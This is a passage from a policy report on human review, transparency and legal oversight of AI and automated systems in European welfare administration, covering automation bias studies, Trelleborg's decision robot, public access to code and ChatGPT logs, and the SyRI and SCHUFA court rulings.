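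The bottom row can also be used to estimate roughly what review adds. If a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time on questions like these, caseworkers will answer about 62 per cent correctly (0.8 × 72.9 + 0.2 × 18.5). That is much better than the 38 per cent they get right alone, but worse than the 80 per cent they would get right by always copying the chatbot. On these figures, caseworkers would improve on the chatbot only if it were right less than about 41 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people do not become more sceptical of a bad chatbot, and in the experiment they did not. By their own estimate, they followed roughly 70 per cent of suggestions, and their impression of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04).

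Real reviewers should do somewhat better than these participants. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and the suggestions came without links to the rules. The caseworkers also cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas a municipal official may work with one law every day. But an official reviewing a four-page memo has to find the error first, while the participants knew which statement to judge.

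Language models still make errors for officials to find. The best model scored about 77 per cent in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models help people with SNAP.

A chatbot's persona may also affect how closely people check its answers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7 per cent of correct answers and 58.7 per cent of incorrect ones. They accepted 90 per cent of the wrong advice from a version called ASHA-Friend-Bot, but only 9.1 per cent from one called Health-Dept-Bot. The second figure matches one answer in eleven, so it may rest on very few cases. It is still worth testing whether a cheerful name and tone make municipal staff less careful.

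### Advice that fits a stereotype

Review can fail because of automation bias, but an official may also accept advice about some people and readily reject it about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc separated these two effects in experiments with Dutch participants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, builds on their work.

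In the first study, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The study found no evidence that the first group followed the prediction more often, as would be expected if people deferred to computers in particular. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

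A later study with Dutch civil servants did not find this selective acceptance. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but such alertness may fade.

The comparison with a human expert measures whether people trust algorithms more than they trust people, but it cannot show whether the participants checked either kind of advice properly. Someone who accepts a colleague's wrong memo as easily as a computer's will still miss the error.

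Officials can make a fair system unfair if they accept its flags more readily for one group than for another. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 people with a Swedish background and 100 with a foreign background, from groups of equal size. Officials clear 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. Investigators will then visit 40 innocent people with a Swedish background and 60 with a foreign background, although the model treated the groups equally. This can happen even when officials review every flag and reject many of them.

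Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested review on a larger scale. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned the third group that relying on its recommendations could lead them to discriminate.

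The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. They stopped doing so when they used the fair system, and they discriminated against women when they used the discriminatory one. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality.

Participants often overrode both systems. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even though following the recommendations would have earned most of them more money. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. An authority could see these overrides and conclude that its staff were thinking for themselves, even though the discriminatory system was still changing whom they chose.

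### What a reviewer needs

Review takes time, which a municipality can easily overlook when it calculates what a drafting tool will save. If a memo takes an hour to write and a draft takes 40 minutes to check properly, the tool saves 20 minutes. A manager who expects to save the whole hour leaves no time for the check. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, make the same point about New Zealand's plans to use AI to compensate for a smaller public service: generating text is cheap, but organisations have to budget for people to check it. Time pressure also contributed to Tromsø's unfinished reference check.

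*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado that measured the time directly. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims took part. When a worker says she quit over safety and her employer disagrees, the official has to send them both questions. The researchers built a language model to draft these questions, and the officials edited the drafts. Each official worked on old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Together, they produced 788 questionnaires. Six quality reviewers compared questionnaires for the same claim without knowing which ones the model had drafted.

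All eight officials found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. The tool sped up cases that were already quick, but in complicated ones, officials spent the time saved on editing the draft.

The trial may understate the tool's value in a busy office, because the officials had no backlog to clear and the questionnaires they wrote without AI were better than those the agency had previously sent. The two officials who said the tool often suggested new topics also wrote better questionnaires with it. But users' enthusiasm was a poor guide to the overall result. That enthusiasm may also fade, as Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline during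 a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

The reviewer also needs information that the system lacks. An official reviewing a summary of a client's file has to open the file or know the client to notice that the summary omits an illness. Social workers who use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings have an advantage here because they were in the room. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied how 39 social workers at 17 UK councils used these tools. The social workers were fully responsible for the notes but had very different ideas of how much checking this required, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) warns that the consequences may be serious if social workers do not review the output properly. A social worker who checks her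 notes several days after a meeting may no longer remember what was said and have only the transcript to rely on.

In child welfare, a model can struggle to supply the missing knowledge itself. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language models to search caseworkers' notes for progress towards the goals in each family's plan. The models could detect routine progress and departures from the plan, but not how a case was developing when this required a social worker's judgement, which is where the practitioners most wanted help. One plan, for example, asked a father to learn to control his anger. A note may record that he attended every session of a course, but someone who knows the family has to judge whether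 the children are now safe. Caseworkers could use such a tool to find notes they had overlooked, but if the model does not select a note, they can infer little from that about whether the family is doing well.

Reasons for an output help a reviewer who can check them. The Dutch childcare benefit officials never received any. In a language model's draft, links to the supporting passages can serve as reasons. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word quotations from the rules, but they were still studying whether these make caseworkers more accurate. The European experiment is a reason for caution, because participants saw how the AI had graded every characteristic of an applicant, including gender, and still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

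Staff must also be able to disagree with a recommendation without suffering for it. In interviews after the European experiment, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. If accepting a draft refusal takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation to a manager, a tired official will accept more refusals. It would be fairer to require a short reason for either choice. Authority matters higher up too. The Dutch technical coordinator who advised compensating the CAF 11 parents was ignored.

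Reviewers need to learn which errors they missed. Participants in the European interviews complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Appeals provide some feedback, but only on the cases people appeal. A municipality could have a second official recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the first official's conclusion. The sample would include cases in which the first official accepted the draft unchanged. The municipality could also put known errors into test drafts and count how many its staff find. If they find 12 of 20, the municipality knows that review catches roughly 60 per cent of such errors, and it can see which ones staff miss.

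Officials may also need regular practice without AI. In AI Watch (2026), a study of eight European administrations for the European Commission, civil servants said they worried about relying too much on generative AI and losing skills. An official who has not written an assessment from scratch for two years may find it harder to see what a draft leaves out.

### Time freed and discretion narrowed in Sweden

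Swedish municipalities have longer experience dividing work between officials and software. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) examines Trelleborg, the first Swedish municipality to automate social assistance decisions. To build its software robot, the municipality filmed a caseworker at work and programmed the same steps. The robot checks the applicant's income against national data and looks for an active plan for finding work. According to municipal reports, it handled 85 per cent of digital applications at least partly and 30 per cent entirely.

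For those 30 per cent, no official reviewed the individual decision. Most were probably straightforward approvals, because the robot's routine for refusals was unfinished. Trelleborg also asked a random sample of about one in ten applicants for documents to back up their figures.

Staff said the change gave them more time for difficult cases, appeals and helping people find work. One caseworker was glad to no longer have to focus on applicants who might be disappointed or threatening. The municipality also reported that more people became self-supporting and that spending on social assistance fell. These results cannot all be attributed to the robot, because Trelleborg had reorganised its work with applicants two years before introducing it and required them to attend frequent meetings about jobs.

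Caseworkers kept final responsibility but made fewer of the decisions. Social assistance often depends on circumstances that do not fit a form, such as a meeting missed because the applicant's child was in hospital. A caseworker who talks to the applicant can take that into account. The robot detects only that her plan is inactive, and an official who later checks its work may see no more than that. Trelleborg argued that the robot's decisions were correct because they followed the rules, but they are correct only if the rules cover the case and the information is complete.

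The evidence for both the gains and the losses has gaps. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen held 11 interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers but none with applicants, and they did not examine whether the decisions were fair. They also mention anecdotal evidence that other municipalities could use the savings to cut budgets instead of giving the freed time to clients. The social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR was worried enough to push for research on the Trelleborg model, and it helped fund Svensson's (2019) report. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a smaller role for robots elsewhere, where they propose decisions that social workers may then review.

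Kungsbacka, south of Gothenburg, adopted the model in 2018. Caseworkers reportedly resigned over it, but this is unconfirmed. The health and social care inspectorate, IVO, recorded a complaint that the municipality had told people on social assistance it would refuse any application not filled in entirely correctly once the electronic system started. The responsible committee replied that its way of working did not depart from the law. If the municipality had done what the complaint described, someone who left one box empty could have lost a month's support over a mistake that a caseworker could clear up with a phone call.

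### When nobody reads the answer first

An official can delay a decision for a day to check it, but a municipal chatbot replies within seconds, so residents read its answers before any official could. If an official had to approve every answer first, the chatbot would effectively become an email service with AI drafts. That may be sensible for some questions, but residents would lose the speed and round-the-clock service for which municipalities buy chatbots.

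The resident is then the only person who can catch the error in time, and is usually less able to do so than the caseworkers in Los Angeles. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study using general-knowledge questions, found that participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong. Asking follow-up questions did not make them more accurate overall. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, while scepticism and digital skills helped. Residents who are used to getting good answers from a chatbot may therefore be the least likely to notice its errors.

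Human review of live conversations can take three forms. The resident can ask for a person, an official can read a sample of the chat logs afterwards, or the municipality can decide in advance which topics the chatbot must not answer questions about.

| Safeguard | When it works | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover on request | During the conversation | Confusing or contradictory answers, and cases the resident knows are unusual | Fluent wrong answers that the resident believes |
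| Checking samples | After the resident has read the answer | Repeated errors, such as an outdated income limit | Rare errors, and errors that depend on facts the resident never mentioned |
| Restricting topics | Before the chatbot answers | Any error on a topic that the system recognises and blocks | Errors on permitted topics, and risky questions in unexpected words |

Handover, which regulators also want chatbots to offer, is the only one of the three that brings in someone who can ask about the resident's circumstances. But it depends on the resident noticing a problem. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), a test of an insurance chatbot, one participant received two contradictory answers and realised that relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision. If the participant had asked only once, there would have been no contradiction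 to notice. A municipality can reduce this dependence by having the system offer to transfer residents to a person whenever they mention a refusal, a debt or a deadline.

Checking a sample of conversations doesn't depend on residents suspecting an error, but it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and an official reads 200 of them, chosen at random. If 1 per cent contain a serious error, she should see about two, with a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains the error, ten residents a month get the wrong answer, and she has an 82 per cent chance of missing all ten. She can improve her chances by sampling from topics where errors are concentrated. If all ten errors occur in the 1,000 conversations about social assistance, reading 200 of those gives her roughly a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

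She also has to recognise the error when she reads it. The log for the man with a partner, who was told only the income limit for single people, would show a correct answer to the question he typed. Finding an error may not help the person who received it. Montferland's chatbot does not identify residents, so the municipality can correct the source for later users but has no obvious way to contact the person who was misinformed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for any system that people supervise through its overall performance: such supervision can handle large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

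Restricting topics is the only one of the three that can prevent a wrong answer even when the resident suspects nothing. A chatbot might explain where to apply for social assistance but refer any question about whether a particular person qualifies to an official. But residents do not always mention that they receive a benefit, so the filter would also have to catch questions such as whether a nephew can stay for the summer. A filter that strict will block many harmless questions about visitors and housing, and the residents who ask them will have to wait for an official. If the municipality has cut its phone hours because it expected the chatbot to take the calls, some of them will get no answer.

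## What could outsiders inspect?

An official who checks a municipality's software works for that municipality. Journalists, unions and researchers are more independent, but they need records that the municipality holds. Sweden has given the public a right to see official documents since 1766, but people who used that right to ask about welfare software still spent years arguing over what counted as a document, a decision or a secret.

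### How Trelleborg's robot worked

Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, fully automated some of its social assistance decisions in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* describes how the software robot works. People applying for the first time meet a caseworker. They then have to reapply every month, and if they do so online, the robot compares the income and expenses they enter with those of the month before. It also fetches tax statements, student loans and other data from a database that draws on seven agencies. The robot decides the application by applying its rules if little has changed, and passes it to a caseworker if the person's situation has changed significantly.

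The robot made decisions in less than a minute, while previously they could take two days. The number of caseworkers processing applications fell from eleven to three. In a presentation, *Handling welfare support with RPA* (Schlyter, 2018), the municipality promised applicants a decision the next day.

Other municipalities may have gained less. Svensson (2023), in *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, studied five that had introduced robots for social assistance, interviewing politicians, managers and caseworkers in 2020 and again in 2022. The municipalities had wanted to become more efficient, but it was doubtful whether they had, because the technology itself took a lot of resources.

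### The union's questions and the source code

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist of the social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked the municipality of Trelleborg how the robot reached its decisions. Trelleborg showed him a short film. He asked for screenshots, waited almost a year without an answer, and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman in September 2019. Trelleborg then sent him some screenshots and a flow chart, and maintained that it had supplied everything he asked for.

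Vinge still could not tell what would lead to a refusal. He wanted the "meaningful information" about the robot's logic that the GDPR entitles people to when an authority processes their data. An applicant would therefore have had a stronger claim than a union. In autumn 2020 he was still waiting for the ombudsman's decision.

Freddi Ramel, a radio journalist, requested the source code. The Danish company that had written it referred him back to Trelleborg, which replied that the code was not an official document. When Ramel appealed, the municipality argued that it was a trade secret. In February 2020 the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ruled that the code was an official document and that Trelleborg had to release it. The court saw no licensed product to protect, because the company had written the software for Trelleborg's own needs and the municipality owned it. It also found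 that releasing the code would not harm any individual.

The ruling may be of limited help to someone who wants to inspect a municipal chatbot. The chatbot's language model usually belongs to a supplier, which can argue much more convincingly that the model is a trade secret. The instructions and documents that a municipality writes for its chatbot are more like Trelleborg's rules, and are harder to withhold as trade secrets.

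The court was wrong about the risk to individuals. After the ruling, journalists at the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also asked for the code. Trelleborg forwarded their request to the supplier, which sent the files without anyone checking them for sensitive data. The data journalism agency J++ found the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people in them, apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare. Trelleborg reported the leak, according to a headline listed in J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), and began investigating how the data had got into the files.

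The data seem to have been in the code since 2017, and the subcontractors working on it could read them. Keeping the code secret would therefore not have fully protected these people, and without the request the municipality might never have noticed the problem. Checking files before release can also fail. In 2025 the county governor's office in Innlandet, Norway, learned that documents it had redacted still contained readable names and identity numbers, because staff had not removed the metadata and bookmarks from the PDF files (Statsforvalteren, 2026).

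The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently out of date. The rules relied on data and other programs that the journalists did not have. The journalists could start to outline a decision tree, but they could not be certain how the robot would treat a particular applicant. Code also does not show whether a rule comes from the law or from office habit. Lupita Svensson, who studies automation in social work, told AlgorithmWatch that municipalities had modelled their robots on caseworkers' procedures and risked copying existing norms too.

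The code revealed the leak and some of the rules, so Vinge went too far when he wrote that having it changed nothing. But a test copy of the robot would have been a better way to answer his question, because outsiders could have entered invented applicants and changed one fact at a time, as reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

### Fifteen agencies said yes

Outsiders can request documents about a system only if they know it exists. In *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, Kaun (2020) describes her survey of 321 Swedish agencies. She asked about every automated decision that directly affected a person and used that person's data, including decisions by software robots. Only 15 of the 213 agencies that replied reported any. Another 84 did not reply in time, and she could not reach the remaining 24.

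If the other 108 agencies used automation at the same rate, the total would be about 23. The larger uncertainty is what agencies counted as a decision. An agency that counts only the investigator's final ruling as a decision, as Försäkringskassan did, could honestly omit a fraud model from its reply.

Even Trelleborg's project leader denied in 2018 that the robot's decisions were fully automated. She argued that an official assessed whether each applicant was available for work, and that an official was formally accountable for every case. Trelleborg also had a legal reason to describe the system this way. At the time, municipal committees could delegate decisions to employees, but almost everyone outside Trelleborg thought the law ruled out delegating them to software.

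Public bodies would find it harder to avoid a question about what their software does. Researchers could ask for a list of systems that calculate payments, select people for checks, draft text or answer residents, along with the documents describing each one. A question about automated decisions would not cover most municipal chatbots, because they give information without formally deciding anything.

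### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Lighthouse Reports first asked Försäkringskassan about its fraud models in October 2021, and the agency refused at once. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens of requests, exchanged hundreds of emails and went to court twice. They wanted technical documentation and evaluations like those they had received in France, Spain and the Netherlands. The agency rejected nearly every request. It would not even say how many people it had flagged using the models or whether it had trained the models on random samples.

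Försäkringskassan argued that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. This can be true of some details. For example, if a model flags parents who claim more than four days in a row, a parent who knows this can cheat for four days and then stop. But knowing how many people the model flags in total, or that it wrongly flags women more often than men, does not help anyone cheat.

The reporters tested the agency's argument by asking for information it had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused, saying the information was confidential. Withholding published information cannot stop anyone from using it, so the agency does not seem to have weighed the risk of each disclosure separately.

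Two Dutch cities disclosed much more. Amsterdam described Smart Check in a public register and gave reporters its results for different groups, and Rotterdam gave them its welfare model. These cases show that an authority can open a fraud model to criticism, but they are weak evidence about whether disclosure helps applicants cheat. Rotterdam had stopped using its model by the time the reporters published their findings, Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months, and neither city is known to have measured whether applicants changed their behaviour.

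An authority could publish error rates by group while a model is in use and release the full model once it is retired. Försäkringskassan has retired its parental benefit model, so its case for keeping the model secret is much weaker. Random checks also reduce the need for secrecy, because knowing about them does not help an applicant avoid being chosen. Trelleborg, for example, asked a random sample of people for supporting documents.

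Secrecy also harms people with correct claims, because a parent who does not know that a model selected her cannot challenge the selection. When the reporters asked Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's fraud algorithm, whether it should be more transparent, he replied, "I don't think we need to be."

### ChatGPT logs as public documents

Tromsø's report on school closures contained invented references but did not show what officials had asked ChatGPT to do, so the newspaper iTromsø first looked for clues in the text. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, estimated that AI had generated 9 of the 18 references, but it handled Norwegian poorly. The reporters therefore built their own detector, using examples of AI text and municipal documents from before 2020. It flagged important passages about research and children's best interests as resembling AI text. The reporters acknowledged that the resemblance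 could not prove AI had written them.

The chat logs could settle the question, but Tromsø refused to release them. iTromsø and two other news organisations appealed. Giske and colleagues recount that the municipality changed its reasons several times, at one point arguing that the logs were not documents. iTromsø then discovered that Tromsø had sent the logs to PwC, the firm reviewing the affair, and argued that this made them external documents open to the public.

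The appeal went to the county governor, a state office that can overrule a municipality's refusal. Tromsø failed to forward the complaint that mentioned PwC, so the newspaper raised the point itself. The governor demanded the logs and, after several months, decided that chat logs fall under Norway's public access law. According to Sivilombudet's *Innsynsguiden* (2026), the Norwegian ombudsman's guide to that law, spending more than two weeks on such an appeal is hard to justify.

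The governor's decision is sound under the guide's legal test. A document is any self-contained set of stored information, whatever the technology. The authority must have received or created it, and it must concern the authority's work. In an earlier case, the prime minister's office compared text messages to phone calls, which it did not have to disclose. The ombudsman rejected the comparison because a phone stores text messages, whereas an ordinary call leaves no record. ChatGPT conversations are stored too, as text messages are.

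The public can request a document written by an authority once the authority has sent it out or finished it. By sending the logs to PwC, Tromsø gave iTromsø a strong argument that this condition was met. A municipality that had kept its logs to itself might have found it easier to argue that they were unfinished or internal. The guide also excludes very informal notes that officials use only as working aids and normally throw away, so the law may not cover every quick question to a chatbot.

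Text messages on an employee's private phone can be covered by the law if they concern the authority's work. By the same reasoning, work conversations in an official's private ChatGPT account may also be covered. But someone has to know enough about them to request them. Authorities can reject requests for whole archives, so a request for the chats behind one report is more likely to succeed than a request for every chat in the town hall.

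iTromsø received several hundred pages, including the request for sources in favour of larger schools and the question about which schools could close. The logs also confirmed that ChatGPT had written much of the text the newspaper's detector had picked out. The public could now compare the prompts with PwC's conclusion that AI had not affected the proposal. Asking ChatGPT which schools could close does not prove that anyone followed its answer, but it does show that the official was asking for more than help with the wording.

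Journalists elsewhere have used the same approach. Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT logs in Washington state, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. The officials' uses of ChatGPT included policy documents, replies to residents and responses to audit recommendations.

### When Dutch officials delete their chats

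The Dutch Open Government Act (Woo) can also cover officials' AI chats, but Hartholt found no practical guidelines for handling them. Officials therefore have little help deciding whether to keep a chat that improved one sentence or one that compared three ways to cut a benefit.

Automatic deletion can unintentionally defeat a request. Suppose a system deletes chats after 30 days and a journalist asks for one on day 25. If the municipality takes six weeks to decide, the chat will be gone unless someone stops the deletion. Hartholt (2026) reports in *Gemeenten ontvingen vorig jaar ruim 13.000 Woo-verzoeken* that municipalities received more than 13,000 Woo requests last year and decide only 62 per cent on time, against a target of 90 per cent for 2026. A municipality should therefore suspend deletion as soon as a request arrives.

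Inspection is harder when staff use accounts their employer does not control. Skipr's *VWS-medewerkers gebruikten gratis AI-tool voor Kamervragen* (2026) reports that staff at the Dutch health ministry used the free version of ChatGPT for parliamentary questions, in breach of government rules. If a chat exists only in an employee's personal account, the ministry may have to rely on that employee to find it and hand it over.

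### What it takes to reconstruct an answer

A chat log records what a resident read, but often not why the chatbot wrote it. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know the prompts, the data and the programming behind a result. A municipality seldom has its supplier's training data, but it can keep the records in the table below if its contract gives it access to them.

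| Record | What to keep | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Every message and its time, plus any rewritten version of the question used for the search | What the resident asked and read |
| Retrieved text | The passages exactly as they were worded that day | Whether the error came from a source |
| System instructions | The standing instructions the model received with the question | Why the answer left out an exception or avoided a topic |
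| Model version | The supplier's exact version name for each model involved | Whether an update changed the answers |
| Settings | The level of randomness, the number of passages fetched and any filters | Why the same question produced different answers |

System instructions deserve as much attention as the model. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, gave one model 50 short dilemmas about the use of street space, with randomness set to zero. The model's answer was a compromise in 24 per cent of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in 48 to 52 per cent with prompts from a collection written by community groups. The test shows that changing the instructions can change a model's advice on the same facts, though it used only one model and one narrow topic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benefits.

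Mushkani warns that responsibility can become fragmented. One company may control the model and another the prompts, while the authority receives the answers without any record of how they were produced. A contract that gives the municipality only the chat log would leave it without that record.

Even with all five records, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the answer, because the model's output varies and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. If the version is still available, the investigator can run the stored question 100 times. If 30 answers contain the wrong income limit, the error in the resident's answer is a common one. If none do, the error may be rare, or one of the records may be incomplete.

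### How long to keep residents' conversations

Most of these records contain little personal information. A municipality can store each version of its instructions, settings and source documents once, link it to thousands of conversations, and keep it for years. Publishing the instructions could help people manipulate the chatbot, much as publishing a fraud model could help some people cheat. Mushkani suggests disclosure in stages, which lets an authority handle a prompt's authorship and change history separately from sensitive text.

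Conversations are much more sensitive. A resident who asks about social assistance may mention debts, an illness or a violent partner, even if the chatbot tells people not to share personal details. If the municipality keeps all conversations for years, a leak could expose thousands of people. But deleting them after three months, as Gorinchem does, leaves residents who discover a mistake later without an official record of the conversation.

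The municipality could offer each resident a copy of the conversation when it ends, with a reference number. It could then delete its own copy fairly soon but keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. If the resident later produced her copy, the municipality could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the text. It should also keep a conversation if someone complains about it, until the case is over. These measures would not help people who never suspect a mistake and so never save a copy. To catch those mistakes, someone has to check a sample of conversations before the municipality deletes them.

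Officials' chats need different treatment. If an official uses a language model to draft a benefit decision, the log of that chat belongs in the case file, where the applicant can ask to see it and the file's confidentiality rules apply.

Researchers who want to know how often a chatbot misleads people need to read many residents' conversations. Removing names may not protect those residents. In a town the size of Doesburg, neighbours might still recognise a widow with four children who has just lost her job at the bakery. The municipality could let researchers read the conversations on its premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only error counts.

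## What did courts and data protection authorities require?

Courts and data protection authorities can order a public body to stop using a system, whereas journalists and researchers can ask for records but cannot give such orders. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended SyRI, a Dutch system that searched linked government files for signs of benefit fraud. The same year, a parent in Gothenburg sued over an algorithm that assigned children to schools, and lost because she could not prove how it worked. In both cases, the government had not let the claimants see the software.

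### How a SyRI project ran

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) had a legal basis from 2014. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and other public bodies could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run a project, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

1. The members of the alliance supplied data. The law allowed 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, health insurance and civic integration.
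2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities merged the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the risk model. The model awarded points for each indicator that applied, and more points for rarer ones. One example of an indicator was having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time.
3. The foundation restored the names of those who scored above a threshold. Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate then decided which of them deserved investigation.
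4. The minister sent the alliance a risk report on each of these people and could keep it in a register for up to two years.

The government announced each project in its official gazette but did not have to tell people that it had used their data or filed a report on them. They could ask whether they were in the register, but few would have had a reason to. Until the judgment, the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, such as Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam.

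Civil rights groups sued the State over SyRI in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets such groups sue on behalf of the people whose interests they protect, so they did not have to find a plaintiff whom SyRI had selected.

### Why the court found no fair balance

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Interference by the state must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must be proportionate to the aim, and the state must have no less intrusive way to achieve that aim.

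The court first assessed how serious the interference was. SyRI could combine a lot of data about someone without their knowledge. A risk report also had a significant effect on that person even if no investigation followed, because several authorities could use it and the police and prosecutors could request it.

The judges accepted SyRI's aim of fighting fraud. Nobody disputed the State's figures of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges said the State did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective.

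The State lost on transparency. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts to find discrepancies. It would not disclose the model or the indicators, even to the court, because people might adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not tell whether the description was accurate or whether the State had done enough to prevent bias against poorer people or people with a migration background. The analysts' review did not solve this, because outsiders could not see how the analysts made their selection either.

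No independent party examined a project before it started. Each member of the alliance assessed whether its own files were necessary, but nobody had to assess the combined data. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The State had done one privacy impact assessment for the legislation. It did not convincingly explain why it had done none for individual projects, even though there had been only five.

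The court weighed all this against the aim, found no fair balance, and declared the provisions on SyRI not binding. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal. It also writes that the court ordered an immediate stop to profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, which overstates the ruling. The judges wrote that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8, and they left the general provision on sharing data between authorities in force. They objected to the lack of insight into the model because no other safeguards made up for it. A government could therefore argue that it may keep some indicators secret if an independent body has examined the model and each project beforehand.

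The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis, or whether SyRI breached specific articles of the GDPR or the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It found a risk of discrimination but did not establish that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It refused to order the State to disclose two of the risk models and pointed the claimants to the administrative courts. It also rejected a demand to destroy all the data because the demand was too general.

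### When a score counts as a decision

The court left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

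An authority can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that the software only calculates a score and that a person decides. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument in the dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the decisions.

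The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it properly because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody has complained.

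The ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). For a benefit agency, the result could differ between stages of a case. Försäkringskassan's scores determined which parents were investigated but not who was paid, because investigators cleared some of them.

Article 22 would therefore apply most plausibly to the selection, if being selected affects a parent seriously enough. Having her money withheld for several weeks is comparable to being refused a loan, but a check she never notices, in which an official only compares two dates in a register, probably is not. The Hague court applied a lower threshold when it found that a risk report alone had a significant effect, relying partly on European guidelines on automated decisions. But it was applying Article 8 of the human rights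 convention, so its finding does not settle how Article 22 applies to benefit checks.

An agency that relies on human review would need figures on what its officials do with the scores. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage, but review adds very little if officials investigate 97 of every 100 people whom the model flags. The agency has a much better argument that people decide if officials drop 60 of the 100 after reading the files.

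The Danish fraud checks resemble the SCHUFA case more closely, because the Joint Data Unit produces the list and a municipality may then investigate. The unit could say that it made no decision, and the municipality could say that it does not know why the model selected someone. The Court of Justice wanted to close this kind of gap in accountability.

Parliament can authorise a benefit risk score even if Article 22 covers it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible reason. The authorising law must require suitable statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also give people the right to have a human intervene, to put their side of the case and to challenge the decision.

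### What the person should be told

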